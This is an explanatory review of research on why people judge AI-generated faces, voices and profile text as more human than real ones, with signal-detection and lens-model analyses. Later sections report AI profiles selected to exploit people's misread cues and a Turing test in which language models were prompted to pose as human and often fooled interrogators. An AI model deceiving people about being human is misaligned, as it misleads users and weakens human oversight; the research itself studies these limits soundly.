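# Why people judge AI-generated faces, text and voices as more real than human ones, and what it means for human oversight of AI

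## What was found and how it is measured

AI hyperrealism is the finding that people judge AI-generated items, such as faces, to be human or real more often than they do real items. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and reported an experiment with 124 White adults in the United States. They saw White faces one at a time and judged whether each was a real human or computer-generated. Half the faces were photographs of real people, and half were made by StyleGAN2, an image generator that learns from photographs. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones.

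Participants judged the AI faces to be human more often than the real faces, by almost 15 percentage points. If they had seen no difference between the two sets, they would have called both human at about the same rate. They got 42.6% of their answers right on average, so reversing every answer would have given a score of 57.4%. Guessing does not produce a stable gap like that. The AI faces must have differed visibly from the real ones, and participants must have responded to the difference but misread what it meant.

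Such an experiment can therefore end in detection above chance, detection at chance, or a reversal. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got the first two results with the same 40 human recordings. One group of 50 listeners heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which copy no particular speaker. These listeners called 81% of the human voices and 41% of the synthetic ones human, so they could tell the difference fairly well. A second group heard the human recordings mixed with voice clones, which imitate a specific person. They called 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones human, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Although listeners judged most of the clones to be human, this was not hyperrealism, because they did not call the clones human more often than the real voices. The rate at which synthetic items pass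 as human is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for real items.

### Origin, trust and quality

All the percentages so far describe origin judgments, meaning whether people thought a human or an AI made an item. Whether people trust the item is a separate question. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, before telling them that some of the voices were synthetic. The generic AI voices averaged 57.9 and the human voices 53.8. The difference is small, but the same listeners later called the generic AI voices human only half as often as the real ones, so a voice can evidently sound both artificial and trustworthy.

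Judging a text's quality or correctness is different from judging who wrote it. An evaluator can misidentify a manuscript's author and still assess its statistics correctly, or the reverse. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of detection studies, Ramos (2026) cites work on application essays and research manuscripts in which evaluators often mistook AI-written documents for human ones and also thought them better. Ramos argues that polished prose was never good evidence of an applicant's suitability, and that checking a paper's methods and results is the same job whoever wrote the sentences.

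Developers of AI systems rely on human judgments at several stages, and they mostly ask about quality. During training, raters (people who score or compare outputs) look at two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use the records of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output raters would prefer. They then adjust the main system so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. In evaluation, raters score or compare a finished model's outputs, often as blind ratings, meaning that they do not know who or what made each item. Once a system is in use, human oversight means that people check, correct or stop its outputs or actions, as when a doctor reads an AI-drafted report before signing it.

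### Hits, false alarms and d′

Most experiments on origin judgments show one item per trial and ask for one of two answers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this a yes/no task and describe the theory that psychologists use to analyse it. The theory assumes that each item leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, here an impression of how artificial a face looks. Impressions vary from face to face, even within one kind of face. The judge answers "AI" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold, called the criterion. If AI faces count as the signal, then calling an AI face "AI" is a hit, and calling a real face "AI" is a false alarm. The results of Miller and colleagues look like this in those terms:

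| | Called AI | Called human |
|---|---|---|
| AI faces | 34.1% (hits) | 65.9% |
| Real faces | 48.9% (false alarms) | 51.1% |

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a judge separates the two kinds of item:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. z(0.5) is 0, smaller proportions give negative values, and larger ones give positive values. For the faces, z(0.341) is about −0.41 and z(0.489) is about −0.03, so d′ is about −0.38. d′ is measured in standard deviations of the participants' impressions. A d′ of zero means no separation, while 93% hits and 31% false alarms, for example, give a d′ of about 2. A d′ of −0.38 means that the average AI face looked less artificial to the participants than the average real face, by a bit more than a third of a standard deviation.

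Miller and colleagues report −0.49 because they calculated d′ for each participant and then took the mean. Calculating d′ from the average rates gives a different result because z spreads out proportions near 0% and 100%. For example, two people with hit rates of 10% and 58.2% have an average hit rate of 34.1%, which gives a z of −0.41, but the average of their separate z values is −0.54. Both methods are valid, but their results are not strictly comparable.

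This method separates sensitivity from response bias, the judge's general tendency to answer "real" or "AI" whatever the item. Someone who answers "real" four times out of five without looking will have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and so a d′ of zero. Such a person misses most AI faces but shows no reversal. The usual measure of bias is c, minus half the sum of the two z values. For the face percentages it is about +0.22, a mild lean towards "human". The sign of c, unlike d′, depends on which items researchers treat as the signal. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, treat human items as the signal, so a lean towards "real" appears as a negative c in their results.

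Textbook accounts treat a negative d′ as a problem with the data. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute it to sampling error or to response confusion, where a person presses "yes" and means "no". Neither explains the face results well. The average d′ in Miller and colleagues' sample was more than five standard errors below zero. They also swapped the left and right answer buttons between participants and excluded anyone who could not say at the end what the task had been. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) has since found the same reversal in new samples, using faces from a newer generator, StyleGAN3.

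### Showing two items at once

Gray and colleagues ran their test in two forms, which makes their paper a useful check on the method. In the first, participants saw one face at a time and answered "real" or "not real". Two untrained control groups of ordinary ability identified only 31% and 30% of the synthetic faces. This was partly bias, since both groups tended to answer "real" in general. But they also answered "real" more often for synthetic faces than for real ones, giving d′ values of −0.49 and −0.47.

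In the second form, a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), new participants saw a real face and a synthetic face side by side and chose the one that was not real. A general inclination to say "real" cannot bias the result, because every trial contains exactly one face of each kind. A preference for one side of the screen favours neither kind of face, because the synthetic face appears on either side at random. Both control groups scored 42%, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing.

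Percentages from this design convert to d′ by a different formula, d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct). The formula includes √2 because the judge compares two impressions that both vary, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. A score of 42% gives a d′ of about −0.29. Gray and colleagues report average d′ values across participants of −0.32 and −0.31.

The two-face result also resolves a technical concern about the one-face evidence. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is free of bias only if the impressions of both kinds of item follow normal curves with the same spread, which cannot be checked with a yes/no task. AI faces might look as artificial as real ones on average but vary less among themselves. A cautious judge, who answered "AI" only for faces that looked unusually artificial, would then give that answer more often for real faces than for AI ones, producing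 a negative d′ even though the averages were equal. That judge would score 50% when shown pairs, but the control groups scored below that.

Task labels are unreliable, so comparing papers requires checking what participants saw on the screen. Miller and colleagues call their one-face task "2AFC" because it offers two possible answers. Under the stricter definition it is a yes/no task, so a bias toward one answer can affect its percentages.

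Neither design establishes a baseline for how often people judge real items to be real. Lavan and colleagues used the same human recordings in their first two experiments, but the share that listeners called human fell from 81% to 62% when clones replaced the less convincing generic voices. They suggest that listeners began to second-guess themselves. If something similar happens with faces, the figure of 51.1% for real photographs partly reflects the synthetic faces shown with them, and would be a poor guide to how people judge a photograph seen on its own. Comparisons between real and synthetic items within one experiment are still valid, but comparisons of raw percentages across experiments may not be.

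### How often people can tell

Few studies in the wider literature find a reversal, where accuracy falls significantly below chance. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Four studies supplied two accuracy estimates each, for a total of 34. The confidence intervals of 25 estimates include 50%, while eight estimates are significantly above 50% and one is significantly below. The low estimate comes from a study in which people judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans. The paper describes their performance as essentially at chance.

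All three voice estimates were above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. But three is a small number, and in one of those voice studies, by Lavan and colleagues, listeners could pick out generic voices but did little or no better than chance with clones. Ivory and colleagues tested the same 172 people on faces and voice clones and found the opposite order, with 65.5% correct for faces (d′ of 0.85) and 54.0% for clones (d′ of 0.20). Whether voices are easier to judge than images seems to depend a good deal on which voices and images are tested.

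Ramos acknowledges most of the review's limits. Ramos searched one database, Scopus, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, sorted by relevance. The studies differed too much for a pooled estimate. Their participants ranged from two expert poets, who both identified an AI-written poem, to several hundred people judging Hungarian stories. The outcome measure is also plain accuracy, which Stanislaw and Todorov list among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

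The intervals are a less obvious problem, because Ramos computed them from the number of raters in each study, not the number of judgments, and many of the studies had very few raters. With 20 raters and an accuracy of 54%, such an interval runs from about one third to nearly three quarters, which is compatible with chance, quite good detection, or accuracy well below chance. One included study, in which 20 language instructors tried to pick out machine translations, reported 28% accuracy, significantly below chance by its own analysis. Another, with 166 participants, reported below-chance identification of AI-generated faces. The review counts neither as below 50%. Its count of one is therefore probably too low, and "near chance" is a less precise description of the other 25 estimates than it sounds.

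Larger datasets give a similar average result, but individual findings vary widely. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers and 86,155 participants, pools results, which Ramos does not, and finds that people detect deepfakes (realistic synthetic or manipulated media) at chance level. Its estimate for audio is 62%, with an interval from 38% to 83%. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. Accuracy was below 50% for images and slightly higher for text and audio. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, however, reports 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgments from more than 12,500 people. Those participants did best on human portraits, where Miller and colleagues found a reversal.

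The choice of generator may explain some of the conflict. Miller and colleagues and Gray and colleagues both used faces from the StyleGAN family. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, which relies on a different technique called diffusion, and their participants called the real faces real more often than the synthetic ones. Even among StyleGAN2 faces, the effect varied by race. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier data set that included faces of several races, they found that people called White AI faces human far more often than real White faces, but there was no such gap for faces of other races.

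## Faces: why average features look real

The faces in Miller and colleagues' experiment came from an earlier paper, *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* by Nightingale and Farid (2022). Nightingale and Farid used StyleGAN2 to generate 400 faces, split equally between men and women and among Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. They matched each one with a photograph of a real person similar in age, race, gender and overall appearance, taken from StyleGAN2's training set, Flickr-Faces-HQ. When 315 people each judged 128 of the real and generated faces, one at a time, they got 48.2% right. Another 219 people, who first learned about common rendering flaws and received feedback after every face, got 59.0% right.

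In a separate experiment, another 223 people rated faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). The synthetic faces averaged 4.82, which was 7.7%, or about a third of a point, higher than the real faces. These participants were not asked which faces were real, so the result does not show that they trusted the synthetic faces because they took them for real people.

When Miller and colleagues analysed the White faces separately, they found that participants had called 69.5% of the AI faces human, but only 52.2% of the real ones (d′ = −0.59). For all other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, which do not differ significantly. Accuracy was therefore about 41% on White faces and 50% on the rest. Only a quarter of the faces were White, so overall accuracy was 48.2%, close enough to chance to hide the reversal.

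Miller and colleagues then ran their own experiment with only the White faces, 100 synthetic and 100 real. Each of the 124 participants saw either the male or the female faces. The reversal was larger for male faces, where participants called 70.9% of AI faces and 50.8% of real ones human, than for female faces (60.7% and 51.4%). Results for individual faces were much more lopsided. Four of the five faces that participants most often called human were synthetic, and four of the five they most often called AI were photographs of real people. Of the participants who saw one real man's face, 90% thought it was computer-generated.

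### Confidence

After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were about equally confident about AI faces (64.8 on average) and real faces (64.6). But more confident participants made fewer errors on real faces (the correlation between confidence and errors was −0.24) and more errors on AI faces (0.39). Both correlations would appear if confident people answered "human" more often, since that answer is right for real faces and wrong for AI faces.

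To account for such tendencies, Miller and colleagues calculated meta-d′, which measures, in the same units as d′, how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their incorrect ones. A negative value means that the person is generally surer when wrong than when right. Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of participants, and both meta-d′ and d′ were negative for 51%. The two measures correlated at 0.48, so the people who did worst on the task also tended to have the least insight into their errors.

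Miller and colleagues describe this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overestimate their ability. But much of it may follow from the reversal. Someone who takes regular features as a sign of a real person will be surest about the most regular faces, and because most of those are synthetic, their surest answers will be wrong most often. Their meta-d′ will be negative even if their confidence accurately reflects how strong the impression was, because they don't know that regular features suggest a synthetic face. Whichever explanation is right, confidence was a bad guide to accuracy for most of this sample.

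### Face-space and the generator

Miller and colleagues took their explanation from face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, each of which is a way faces differ. An average face lies at the centre. Most people are close to average on most features, so faces crowd together near the centre. A face there is easy to confuse with its many neighbours, which makes it hard to remember. It also tends to seem familiar and attractive. A distinctive face lies further out, where it has few neighbours and is easier to remember.

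The theory is relevant to AI faces because of how StyleGAN2 learns. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which has access to photographs of real faces, classifies the image as real or generated. The generator adjusts to make the next image harder to classify, and training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones. Common combinations of features appear much more often in training than rare ones, so the generator learns the common ones best and its output is biased towards them.

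Developers often strengthen this tendency with the "truncation trick". As Ivory and Nightingale (2026) explain in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, the software moves the generator's random starting numbers closer to their average before producing a face. This gives cleaner images with fewer distortions, but less variety. Faces from a GAN should therefore lie closer to the centre of face-space than real faces do.

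To test this, Miller and colleagues recruited 610 new participants, who each rated faces on one of 14 attributes. The scale ran from 0 to 100 for every attribute except age, which was rated in years. The participants did not know that any of the faces were synthetic, and the researchers excluded 44 others who guessed. Four attributes came from face-space theory: distinctiveness, memorability, familiarity and attractiveness. Nine came from what participants in the first experiment said they had looked at, and age served as a control. Those earlier participants mentioned skin, eyes, image quality and symmetry especially often, but were not always sure how to interpret them. One wrote, "Are they too symmetrical? Are they weirdly not symmetrical?"

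The ratings supported the theory's prediction about the faces. Raters found the AI faces less distinctive than the real ones (39.9 against 52.6) and less memorable, but more familiar and more attractive. The largest difference was in how well proportioned the faces looked, with averages of 71.1 for AI faces and 50.2 for real ones.

### Which cues people misread

A difference between AI and real faces produces a reversal only if people misinterpret it. Miller and colleagues examined this with a lens model, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, people cannot directly see whether a face is real, so they judge it through visible cues, as if through a lens. For each cue, the model estimates cue validity, which is how strongly the cue differs between AI and real faces, and cue use, which is how strongly the cue is associated with people answering "human" when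 the other cues are held constant.

Multiplying a cue's validity by its use gives its contribution to the overall result. For proportions, validity is −0.81, where the minus sign means that AI faces had more of the attribute, and use is +0.58, because people were more likely to call well-proportioned faces human. The product is −0.47, a large push towards the wrong answer. For attractiveness, validity is −0.54, because AI faces were more attractive, and use is −0.28, because people treated attractiveness as a sign of AI. The product is +0.15, a push towards the right answer. The table gives the average ratings and the model's estimates for nine of the attributes, from the main paper and Miller and colleagues' supplemental materials.

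| Attribute | AI faces | Real faces | Cue use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | 71.1 | 50.2 | +0.58 | −0.47 |
| Familiar | 31.4 | 21.9 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Memorable | 44.0 | 55.2 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Attractive | 56.5 | 41.6 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Symmetrical | 66.7 | 51.4 | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | 62.8 | 47.2 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Distinctive | 39.9 | 52.6 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
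| Good image quality | 72.8 | 62.0 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Smooth skin | 65.0 | 60.6 | −0.56 | +0.06 |

People tended to judge well-proportioned, familiar-looking and forgettable faces as real, though these qualities were more typical of the AI faces. They used attractiveness, symmetry and lighting correctly, but these cues had too little influence to make up for the errors. Distinctiveness and image quality would have helped, but people made almost no use of them. Miller and colleagues also count expressiveness among the neglected cues. Real faces were somewhat more expressive, and people were slightly more likely to judge expressive faces as real, but the contribution of this cue was not statistically significant.

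Participants also treated smooth skin as a sign of AI, relying on it almost as heavily as on proportions. This helped them very little because the AI faces in these images had skin barely smoother than that of the real ones, though the cue would work with cruder computer graphics.

The three cues that people misused add up to −0.67, and the three they used correctly add up to +0.37. The total effect was −0.41, of which −0.22 remained after the model accounted for all 14 attributes. Miller and colleagues write that the attributes explain most of the effect, but by these figures they explain slightly less than half of it on balance, because the correct and incorrect uses partly cancel out. Something about the AI faces that none of the 14 ratings captured also made them look human.

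The model supports face-space theory less directly than the paper's summary suggests. Of the four attributes that came from the theory, familiarity and memorability pushed judgments the wrong way, attractiveness pushed them the right way, and distinctiveness had no effect. Their combined effect is about −0.06. Most of the effect came from proportions, which Miller and colleagues included because participants had mentioned them. A defender of the theory could reply that a face near the centre of face-space has ordinary proportions almost by definition. The ratings also overlap heavily, so it is uncertain how much each one contributes. Because the analysis is correlational, changing only a face's proportions would better test whether they cause people to call it human.

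Miller and colleagues also gave the 14 average ratings for each face to a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on nine tenths of the faces and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had classified every face. It correctly identified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 real ones, an accuracy of 94%. The best human participant reached 80%. The classifier used only people's ratings, so people could evidently perceive the differences between AI and real faces.

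The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it learned from faces labelled with the correct answers and used the pooled impressions of at least 20 people on each attribute. Participants in the first experiment had only their own impressions and no feedback. The 94% therefore shows that the ratings contained enough information, but not how much of it one person could learn to use. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) have since built a training method on global impressions of this kind, described in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*.

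### Is it really averageness?

Ratings of distinctiveness are impressions and might reflect something other than the shape of a face, so Ivory and Nightingale measured shape directly. They used 400 real faces and 400 StyleGAN2 faces from Nightingale and Farid's set, plus 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software located 478 landmarks on each face. They then aligned the faces, calculated an average real face for each combination of gender and race, and measured how far each face was from its group's average.

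Both kinds of synthetic face were closer to the average than real faces. The mean distance was 0.046 for StyleGAN2, 0.047 for Firefly and 0.053 for real faces, in the units of the aligned landmarks. But Ivory and Nightingale compared these distances with existing judgments of whether the faces were real or synthetic, and found no significant relationship between averageness and accuracy in any of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race. They conclude that averageness had minimal influence on whether people judged a face correctly.

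Their results don't rule out a small effect, because each of the 24 tests used only 50 faces. For StyleGAN2 faces, all eight estimates are in the direction Miller and colleagues would predict, with accuracy falling by one to five percentage points for each standard deviation increase in averageness. Eight out of eight would be unusual if there were no relationship. But StyleGAN2 faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than real ones, so an effect of this size would account for two or three percentage points at most, compared with a gap of 17 points for White faces in Nightingale and Farid's data.

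This is consistent with the lens model, in which distinctiveness also had no weight. Neither study suggests that people recognise a face as average and conclude that it is real. If averageness matters, it matters through the impressions that tend to come with it. Landmarks capture only some of what produces those impressions, because they do not record skin, hair, lighting or background.

A memory experiment gives the theory some unexpected support. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) showed 54 people a series of White faces and later asked them to pick the face they had seen from each of several pairs. Participants recognised 72.9% of the AI faces and 66.6% of the real ones, which at first seems to contradict the claim that AI faces are less memorable.

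The advantage for AI faces came entirely from pairs that mixed an AI face with a real one. When both faces were synthetic, participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% when both were real. This is what we would expect if AI faces sit close together in face-space, making them harder to tell apart. In mixed pairs, participants were right 79.8% of the time when they had seen the AI face before, but only 58.2% of the time when they had seen the real one. They tended to choose the AI face whether or not they had seen it, which looks more like a false sense of familiarity than better memory.

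The evidence on attractiveness is more mixed. In Miller and colleagues' lens model, people treated attractiveness as a sign of AI. But in *Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025), 150 participants rated 109 pictures of faces and were less likely to judge the attractive ones artificial. The two results may be compatible, because the lens model estimates the effect of attractiveness among faces that are equal in other qualities, such as good proportions and smooth skin. An attractive face usually has several of these qualities at once, and some of them made people answer "human". Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat the direction of any single cue's effect as settled.

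### Why White faces?

Miller and colleagues attribute the difference by race to the training data. Two of them classified a random sample of 1,046 images from Flickr-Faces-HQ and found that about 69% showed White people. A generator trained on more White faces than all others combined should learn their regularities best, and so make White faces especially average. Amy Dawel, the paper's senior author, also attributes the difference to this imbalance in the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*.

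The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Participants in the rating experiment saw only White faces, so the ratings cannot show whether the AI faces of other races were less average, or whether people read their features differently. Miller and colleagues suggest testing this by training one GAN on equal numbers of faces of each race and comparing it with GANs trained on separate groups. They do rule out image screening as the cause of the reversal for White faces alone, because Nightingale and Farid had removed images with obvious flaws by the same criteria for every race.

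The race of the viewers is harder to dismiss. About 73% of Nightingale and Farid's participants were White. Miller and colleagues found that these participants and the others did not differ significantly in how they judged the White faces. But they recruited only White people for their own experiments, because people often perceive faces of other races differently. Their account of which cues people misread therefore comes from White US residents aged 18 to 50 looking at White faces from one generator.

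### Newer generators

StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, and most current image generators use diffusion instead. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written description. Ivory and Nightingale point out that diffusion models tend to reproduce the variety of their training images more fully than GANs do, and that they do not use the truncation trick. If the reversal depended on GANs' reduced variety and the truncation trick, it should have faded as diffusion models replaced GANs.

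In one experiment, people judged faces made by a diffusion model to be real more often than faces in real photographs. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, uploaded 96 of the real photographs from Nightingale and Farid's set to ChatGPT. For each one, they asked it to create a new, fictional person with the same gender, ethnicity, background and lighting. ChatGPT produced the images with OpenAI's diffusion model DALL·E. The 110 participants got 43% of their answers right, with a d′ of −0.50, almost exactly what Miller and colleagues had found. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that participants had about an 80% chance of calling a synthetic face a real photo, and about a 62% chance for a real face.

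This result also weakens the idea that only White faces produce a reversal. Kramer and colleagues used equal numbers of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian faces. If participants had scored 50% on the other three groups, their accuracy on White faces would have had to be about 22% to bring the average down to 43%. It seems more likely that the reversal extends to several groups. OpenAI has not disclosed DALL·E's training data, so there is no equivalent of the 69% figure.

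Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, contrast, colour and blur of the synthetic images to match the real photographs. Unaltered images from ChatGPT were sharper and more uniform, and might have been easier to spot. But the real photographs that their participants took for fakes were largely the same ones that Nightingale and Farid's participants did (a correlation of 0.66), although the two groups had seen them alongside different synthetic faces. Something about certain real faces makes them look artificial to people in general.

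A second experiment replaced the fictional people with celebrities. Accuracy was 52%, no better than chance. The better participants knew a celebrity's face, the more inclined they were to call any image of that person real, a pattern that recalls the lens model. From the least to the most familiar celebrities, the estimated rate of "real" answers rose from 59% to 79% for photographs and from 66% to 71% for synthetic images. Familiarity therefore helped people accept real photographs but not detect synthetic images. Placing two labelled photographs of the same celebrity next to the image raised overall accuracy to 58%.

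Other diffusion faces have not produced a reversal. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from Adobe Firefly with GAN faces and photographs, and found the Firefly faces less photorealistic than the GAN faces. Overall accuracy among the 169 participants was 58.4%, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. Whether people misjudge the faces must therefore depend on the particular model and how researchers obtain and select the images, as well as on the change from GANs to diffusion.

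McGuire and colleagues also repeated the trust experiment with new participants. Trust ratings averaged 4.70 out of 7 for diffusion faces, 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real faces. The gap between GAN and real faces is close to the one Nightingale and Farid had reported. People trusted diffusion faces most, even though those faces did not look the most real.

Averageness explains only part of this. Ivory and Nightingale found that faces closer to the average seemed more trustworthy in five of the eight groups of GAN faces, most strongly for White women, but in only three of the eight groups of diffusion faces. The two kinds of face were about equally average, so averageness cannot explain why people trusted the diffusion faces more.

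Even White faces do not reliably produce a reversal. In the last part of their experiment, Sulimani and colleagues asked participants which faces were AI-generated, and the participants were right about 65% of the time for both kinds. The images were unusual in that the researchers had converted them to greyscale, cropped out the hair and the outline of the face, and taken the real ones from a research database rather than from people's online photographs. Two thirds of the participants said they had looked at skin texture and other surface details, which may have been more informative in these images than in the ones Miller and colleagues used.

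Two recent reports of poor detection are compatible with hyperrealism but do not establish it. Sarno, Solorio and colleagues (2026), in *Framing digital inauthenticity*, compared people's ability to detect AI faces with their ability to detect scams in messages such as phishing emails. As Ramos notes, their 166 participants identified AI faces at a rate below chance. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces* (2026) reports that students in an experiment there recognised only 33% of artificial faces. Both results are hit rates, which a general tendency to answer "real" would also lower.

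Researchers usually discard synthetic images with visible flaws before an experiment begins, so the results describe the selected faces, not everything a generator produces. Miller and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that people who use fake faces online, for example to commit fraud, also discard the bad ones. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) points out that many diffusion images of people still contain flaws that humans can identify.

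However, screening alone does not cause a reversal. The researchers who made the Firefly faces had also removed the obvious failures. UNSW Sydney's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which people of average face-recognition ability still did slightly better than chance after such screening.

Images without people can be just as hard to detect. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs of landscapes, buildings and interiors, and 25 synthetic images from five generators. Participants identified AI-generated images 63.7% of the time overall, but only 29% of the time when the images came from FLUX.1-dev, an openly available model. The 29% figure is based on only five images, which the researchers picked from the model's output, and the survey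 took place in April 2025, before many current generators existed.

It is also a hit rate, so it does not establish hyperrealism either. Face-space theory does not apply to images of kitchens or coastlines, but Miller and colleagues suggest that the broader idea, that generators favour the most common patterns in their training data, could extend to other images and to text. Some of Högemann and colleagues' participants noticed something similar, describing the newer images as "too perfect" and using that as a reason to call them AI.

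## Text and conversation: features mistaken for signs of a human author

People misread features of text much as they misread features of faces, though with text the errors usually reduce accuracy only to chance. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied the short descriptions of themselves that people post online. They collected profiles from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the job platform Guru. They then trained language models on each collection to generate new profiles, using GPT-2 for Airbnb and GPT-3 for the other two.

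Six experiments with 4,600 participants used 7,600 profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for judging at least three quarters of the profiles correctly nor feedback after each answer made a difference to accuracy.

Participants did, however, agree with one another about individual profiles slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Since this agreement did not make them accurate, some of the cues they shared must have been useless or misleading.

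To find those cues, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to explain one of their answers, then measured about 180 features of the profiles, such as pronouns, word length and emotional language. Another 1,300 people marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers narrowed the list to 15 features and fitted two statistical models, one relating each feature to the odds that participants suspected AI, and the other to the odds that AI wrote the profile. These correspond roughly to cue use and cue validity in the lens model for faces. In both models, a value above 1 means the feature is associated with higher odds of AI, and a value below 1 with lower odds.

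| Feature | Odds ratio for being judged AI | Odds ratio for being AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (not significant) |

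Participants correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI. They also suspected grammatical errors, long words and rare word pairs, but these were more common in the human profiles. They took conversational words and contractions such as "I'm" as signs of a human author. They were right about conversational words, but contractions were more common in the AI profiles.

First-person pronouns and family words swayed people towards answering "human" more strongly than contractions did, but they didn't help people identify the author, because the AI profiles contained them about as often as the real ones. One GPT-2 profile describes a teacher who lives in Vermont with a wife and enjoys skiing there in the summer. The mention of a wife makes the author sound human, but the summer skiing is a better clue because it is implausible.

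The valid cues were weak but usable. Jakesch and colleagues tested a rule that called a profile AI-generated if at least one in three raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right for 58.8% of profiles, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly.

The researchers then tested whether they could exploit the misread cues. They trained classifiers to predict which profiles people would judge human, generated many new AI profiles, and kept the highest-scoring 20%. Although the classifiers predicted only about 58% of people's answers correctly, new participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of profiles written by people and 51.6% of unselected AI profiles. The rates for selected and human profiles give a d′ of about −0.36, almost the same as the −0.38 for the White faces in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

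One of the selected freelancer profiles describes a mother of three and grandmother of two who lives in Iowa and loves telling stories. An employer would learn almost nothing from it about what work she could do, so a text can seem very human without serving its purpose.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human writers because Jakesch and colleagues filtered only the AI profiles. Keeping only the highest-scoring fifth of the real profiles would presumably have raised the share judged human too. The experiment shows that people's errors are predictable enough to exploit, even with a weak classifier, but ordinary AI profiles did not seem more human than real ones.

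### Chat partners

In a conversation, people can ask questions instead of judging a fixed text. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two "witnesses", a person and a machine, and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 such games with 284 participants for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

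The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Each language model received a prompt (written instructions) telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included facts about the game and recent news. In some games, Jones and Bergen also told the model to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the AI as the human.

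| AI witness | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona and 36% of the time when it did not. By the formula for paired items, d′ was about −0.9 with the persona, a strong reversal, and +0.5 without it, which is fairly good detection. Both prompts told GPT-4.5 to pass as human, so the difference comes from the persona, not from a fixed property of the model.

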